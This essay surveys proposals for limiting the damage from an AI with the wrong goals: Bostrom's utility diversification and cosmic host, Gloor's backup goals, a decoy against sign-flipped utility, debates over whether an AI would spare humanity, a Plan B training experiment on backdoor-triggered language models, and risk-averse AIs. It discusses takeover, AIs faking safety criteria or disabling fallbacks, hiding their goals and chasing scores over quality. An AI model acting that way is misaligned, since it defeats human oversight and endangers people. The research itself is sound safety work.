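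People have disagreed for years about whether such reasoning could protect them from an AI with the wrong goals. Nate Soares has argued that decision theory will not save us. The online essay *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* defends the opposite view, and traces the idea of using simulation arguments or acausal trade for this purpose to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. That debate is mostly about an AI whose makers gave it no special reason to trade. The cookie would provide one, but it wouldn't make the AIs on the other side of the trade care about us. Even a friendly civilisation might find better uses for the resources it was willing to spend on distant strangers.

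### From trading partners to a cosmic host

Ten years later, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom 2024) returned to the idea that distant superintelligences might coordinate by predicting one another, though it doesn't mention porous values or utility diversification. The draft is about the "cosmic host", the entity or entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. These might be advanced civilisations elsewhere in a vast universe, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. Bostrom thinks that some kind of host probably exists and that its members may have developed shared norms.

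Humanity would then have prudential and moral reasons to build a superintelligence that respected those norms. Bostrom compares the moral case to sharing a sleeping compartment on a train with people who all want the window open. You may owe them some deference even if you are strong enough to close it. The 2014 paper mentions this kind of consideration briefly, but there the designers choose γ, which sets how much influence to offer. In the 2024 draft, the cosmic order determines how hard a civilisation may push for its own goals, and humanity shouldn't insist on the division it finds fairest.

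Resource-satiable goals could also make an AI a better neighbour. Such a goal could be technically easier to give a superintelligence than full alignment with human wishes, and the host might find the result acceptable. Bostrom thinks human values are quite satiable, since we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. The host might therefore want us to solve alignment if failures tend to produce AIs with competing, resource-hungry goals. But if failures everywhere produce the same goal, and the host consists mostly of misaligned AIs, it may prefer that we fail too. A cookie would also be much less useful in that case, because most of the AIs making one would be trying to spread that goal.

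*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 critique, argues that the idea depends on poorly supported assumptions about what superintelligences want, whether aliens are rational and inclined to expand, and whether very different minds come to think alike. It distinguishes norms that arise through contact, through bargaining over influence and through acausal coordination. The last looks especially fragile because it requires civilisations that have never met to predict each other's decisions. The critique also reports early tests in which current language models tended to keep a human-centred outlook even when given written principles that favoured cosmic norms, though this is weak evidence about superintelligences.

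The cookie scheme could survive some of this criticism, because it needs willing traders, not a universal norm. If only one alien AI in a million would trade, instead of one in a hundred, our paperclip maximiser would give up at most about 10^4 galaxies. The same three factors of 1% would then leave people a hundredth of a galaxy, which is still about a billion stars if the galaxy is like ours.

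## From 2016 to 2026: preparing for an AI whose goals are wrong

After 2014, other researchers looked for ways to make the outcome less bad if an AI ends up with the wrong goals. Lukas Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, called for "fail-safe" measures, which would reduce the suffering an AI causes if its makers fail to control it. Gloor wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent vast amounts of future suffering. Gloor's paper does not discuss Bostrom's, but two of its arguments count against utility diversification.

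### Near misses and AIs that want little

A near miss is an AI whose goals come close to human values but contain an error that makes the outcome worse than if the AI were indifferent to those values. In Gloor's example, the designers try to describe human-like beings and the conditions that are good for them. Because of a programming mistake or a loophole, the conditions they specify are bad for these beings, and the AI fills as much of the universe as it can with miserable creatures. An AI that cared only about paperclips would have no reason to create such creatures for their own sake.

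Adding a human component to a mixture creates the risk of a near miss that causes suffering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the component has a 90% chance of working, a 9% chance of doing nothing and a 1% chance of producing a near miss. Someone who thinks the near miss would be as bad as success would be good should include the component, but someone who thinks it would be a hundred times as bad should leave it out. A satiable component limits the damage, because an AI that can satisfy it with one galaxy will fill only one galaxy with suffering, though that could still be far more than Earth has ever contained.

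Gloor's other argument is about AIs whose goals have nothing to do with people. Such an AI could cause suffering as a side effect, for example by simulating evolution in enough detail to create minds that feel pain. A paperclip maximiser would run few such simulations, since any matter it used for them could have become paperclips. A "paperclip protector", whose only goal is to keep a single paperclip safe, has almost no other use for its resources. Suppose a simulation takes a millionth of an AI's resources and raises its chance of success by a billionth. The protector would run it, but the maximiser wouldn't, because it would lose about a thousand times more than it gained.

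This argument counts against making every component of a mixture satiable, which otherwise looks like a good way to restrain an AI. It is weaker against adding one satiable component to an insatiable main goal, because the AI would still use every spare resource for the main goal. The argument is also speculative, because nobody knows whether the computations would involve suffering. Gloor also notes that protectors might make deals with maximisers and end up helping them with their goals.

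Gloor's own suggestion is a backup goal, a simpler and less ambitious goal that takes over if the main one fails certain safety criteria. In a mixture, all the components influence the AI at once. A backup goal takes no resources from the main goal while the main goal is working, whereas a mixture always takes some. But a mixture doesn't need anyone to notice that the main goal has failed. Gloor acknowledges that it would be hard to find criteria that people with different values accept and to ensure that the backup takes over at the right time. An AI that is already superintelligent would also have a reason to fake meeting the criteria or to disable the switch to the backup.

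Gloor suggests that teams that take few safety precautions use "dummy goals" in early research. These would be easy to program and interesting enough to test an AI's abilities, and they would lead to a tolerable outcome if the AI unexpectedly became superintelligent.

### A decoy for a reversed goal

Gloor warns that an AI with no explicit preference against suffering would create suffering minds for even the slightest benefit. Designers might therefore want to add a component that penalises suffering. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a reason to hesitate. If an AI contains a full description of human values, it also contains the information needed to find the worst possible outcome. A single error that reversed the sign of its utility function would make it pursue that outcome. Someone could also try to extort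 the AI by threatening to bring that outcome about.

The entry considers adding a harmless decoy, W, to the utility function V, so that the AI's goal is U = V + W. Under W, the worst possible thing is a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. If the sign of U flipped, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which would be no worse than filling it with paperclips. Suppose each unit of resources could lower V by at most 1 but could lower W by 2 if the AI used it to make the papers. The reversed AI would then use all its resources to make them. The designers want this all-or-nothing behaviour here, although it makes a plain sum a poor hedge in other cases.

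As Arbital explains, the decoy wouldn't work as stated. The AI would realise that nobody would ever make the papers if its utility function didn't single them out, so it would have a reason to leave W out of any successor it built. A possible fix is to choose an event that people don't care about but that would happen at some point anyway. The designers would then have to weight W so that the AI made only a small effort to prevent the event and didn't neglect V.

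The entry's preferred, deeper solution is to avoid giving an early AI a complete description of human values. The AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects that its operators hadn't approved. If it learned from human judgments, people would give death and fates worse than death the same label, "bad".

Designers could use the same idea in Bostrom's mixture. If U2 gave a score of 0 both to everyone's death and to anything worse, an AI with a reversed sign would have no reason to prefer misery to death. One reader of the entry objects that an AI working as intended would then have no reason to prefer death to misery. Another doubts that an AI could learn what people value without also learning what they want to avoid.

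### Whether a very small weight would save anyone

Some researchers have asked whether an AI might spare people simply because doing so would take so few of its resources, even if nobody had deliberately included a human component in its goals.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI indifferent to people would kill them. It could use the energy in the biosphere and the Sun, and it would want to stop people from building a rival. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in a comment that this left out how small the benefit was. He estimated that killing everyone would increase the AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth, and that keeping Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month.

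When sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources, even a very weak preference about them could decide whether they live. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano pointed out that people would spend much more than that on many causes, including respecting gods they don't believe in. A slight dislike of people could also be enough for the AI not to spare them.

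Christiano still thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions. AIs might fight each other and need Earth's resources to win, or a weaker AI might kill people to secure its takeover. A weight of a billionth in a mixture wouldn't help much in those cases, because the AI might lose if it spared people.

Soares agreed that an AI might well care slightly about something resembling humans. But he expected it to build an "optimized" imitation of humanity, much as people who wanted to preserve nature might remove the suffering of wild animals if they could. He also thought aliens might offer the AI something in return for preserving people's brain states, which is close to what Bostrom hoped to achieve with porous values. He thought making an AI care even slightly about people in the right way was almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

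Yudkowsky made a narrower argument in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). An AI that enclosed the Sun to collect its energy would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that energy by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Arnault could afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will. This is a good reply to people who think the size of the solar system alone will keep us safe, but it doesn't refute Christiano, who argues that the AI might want, at least a little, to spare people.

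Yudkowsky and Soares address that possibility in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish an AI that has all human values at a low weight from one that has only some human-like values. Suppose an AI devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might permanently enforce the values of the 2020s, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. Its other preferences could distort this one, for example by making it want to edit the people it preserved.

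In utility diversification, giving a component a low weight doesn't make it easier to define. Bostrom's formula keeps U2 separate from U1, so wanting paperclips wouldn't change what counts as a good life under U2. But the AI would try to satisfy U2 with as few resources as possible. If digital copies of people in a small simulation scored as well as living people on Earth, it would choose the copies. A small weight on U2 might be enough to save people, but only if U2 already excludes the low-resource substitutes they would hate.

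### Training a second-best preference

Julian Stastny, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, gave a talk called *Plan B* for the research organisation FAR.AI (Stastny, 2025). He asked whether developers could train a fallback into a language model whose main safety training had failed. He named several properties that might make a misaligned AI less harmful, including Bostrom's porous values, diminishing returns to resources and a lack of spite.

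Stastny gave several reasons why partly fixing a misaligned model's goals might be easier than fully aligning it. A model that behaves well in training only to gain power later could have almost any long-term goal, so training might change some details of that goal without removing it. The model may also use some of the same internal mechanisms for its good and bad behaviour. Finally, some goals are compatible. For example, a model whose goal is to make paperclips might make red ones if someone else wants red things.

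In the main experiment, Stastny and his collaborators first trained models to answer harmful requests usefully when a hidden trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. They then trained the models further without the trigger, rewarding refusals over useless answers to harmful requests, and useless answers over useful ones. They also rewarded helpful answers to harmless requests, so that the models wouldn't become useless in general. Each stage used about 3,000 to 5,000 examples.

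The models were Llama-3 8B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Mistral Small, which has about 22 billion parameters. After the first stage, another AI system rated their triggered answers at about 7.5 out of 10 for usefulness. Standard safety training, which only taught the models to prefer refusal, barely changed this rating. Plan B greatly reduced the most harmful answers in all three models, though some remained. The models' performance on two general benchmarks didn't fall much, but they refused harmful requests somewhat less often, usually giving useless answers instead.

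Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, suggested a control to test whether Plan B worked only by confusing the models with unexpected training data. The control replaced the useless answers with refusals in German. At first this removed much of the triggered behaviour, apparently because the English refusals were all the same stock sentence, which made German ones very unexpected. When the team used more varied refusals written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the German control still beat standard training, but Plan B beat both. The control mostly made the models refuse more often, while Plan B mostly made their answers less useful. These results are fairly good evidence that the ranking itself had an effect.

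The ranking is closer to Gloor's backup goal than to a mixture, because the useless answer matters only when the model doesn't refuse. Unlike a backup goal, the ranking doesn't need a separate test to detect the failure. The experiment shows that training can affect what a model does when a trigger is present, even if the training never includes that trigger.

But the researchers had themselves put the bad behaviour into the models, which were small and gave written answers rather than acting as agents with long-term plans. They did not try to give a model porous or satiable values. Stastny was unsure whether to call the result a backup plan or a small step towards full alignment, and expected that repeatedly retraining the harmful behaviour would make a model resist Plan B. *Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) also found that changing how language models fail under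 attack can make harmful failures rarer and less damaging.

### Making an AI cheap to satisfy

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, both philosophers, propose shaping how much an AI wants, whatever it wants. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, they suggest training AIs to treat resources as having diminishing value. This develops Shulman's idea that people could buy the cooperation of an easily satisfied AI. They recommend the utility function

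u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future income. The number α sets how quickly extra wealth stops mattering. Utility can never exceed 1, and the AI's attitude to a given gamble stays the same as it gets richer.

Suppose α is 0.01 and the AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and a 50% chance of ending up with nothing. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay it x dollars as promised. Taking over the universe gives a utility of almost 1, so the AI cooperates if

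0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50

This requires x to exceed 100 × ln 51, or about $393. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that the offer must be about $394, equivalent to roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year. An AI whose utility was proportional to its resources would have to be offered about 98% of the universe at the same odds.

The AI doesn't have to be so risk-averse. With α at 0.000001, it would be close to indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, but paying it about $3.94 million would still keep it from rebelling. That comes to around $1,000 a day, and a powerful AI's work could be worth much more. If α were too high, the AI might prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394.

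Thornley and MacAskill also consider making the AI want "points" that its developers control, which would cost almost nothing. They reject this because the AI might also have an unlimited desire for paperclips, and could still rebel to get them. The same problem arises when designers add a satiable component to an insatiable main goal. Training the AI to be risk-averse about resources in general is meant to constrain its pursuit of anything that resources can help it get.

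The payments work only if the AI thinks it is more likely to receive them than to win a rebellion. A very powerful AI might be almost certain of winning, so Thornley and MacAskill mainly want to use the method on earlier systems, which could then help make later ones safe. If a risk-averse AI did take over, it might behave like Gloor's paperclip protector, with a universe of resources and little to use them for except protecting what it has.

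Training might also fail to carry over to a real chance to take over the world. Developers could train an AI on gambles worth less than $1,000 and test it on ones worth up to $100,000, but they couldn't safely test it with a real chance at takeover. Thornley and MacAskill cite early experiments in which language models trained on small stakes remained substantially, though imperfectly, risk-averse at astronomical ones. But the models' choices about taking over were hypothetical, and a model that was already hiding its goals could give the expected answers.

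Yudkowsky doubts that an AI would stay easy to satisfy. An AI content with "good enough" might build a successor that always wants more, since building it would also be good enough. This objection has less force against Thornley and MacAskill's AI, which maximises expected utility, because a successor that took larger risks would lower that utility. Yudkowsky also argues that if an AI's goals have a hundred parts, one of them will probably always benefit from more energy. This still applies if training leaves even one part of the AI's goals impossible to satisfy fully.

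Applying the formula to human welfare is also dangerous, because utility has a ceiling of 1 but no floor. At a welfare level of −2,000, utility is about −485 million. An AI that cared only about welfare might refuse to do something very likely to help people because it slightly raised the risk of a hellish future. It might even kill everyone to rule that future out. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining this utility function with a goal of maximising welfare without other constraints. Bostrom's U2 avoids this problem because it has a floor at zero, but it gives the AI no reason to prevent an outcome at the floor from getting worse.

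In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), Alex Mallen proposes a more immediate use of preferences that take little to satisfy. Developers would satisfy some of an AI's unintended wishes as long as they hadn't caught it behaving dangerously and doing so didn't make it less useful or risk making it more ambitious. Mallen's main example is an AI that mostly wants to help but does sloppy safety research because it also wants high scores. Giving it the scores might let it concentrate on the research. Mallen would still rather avoid creating the unwanted motive.
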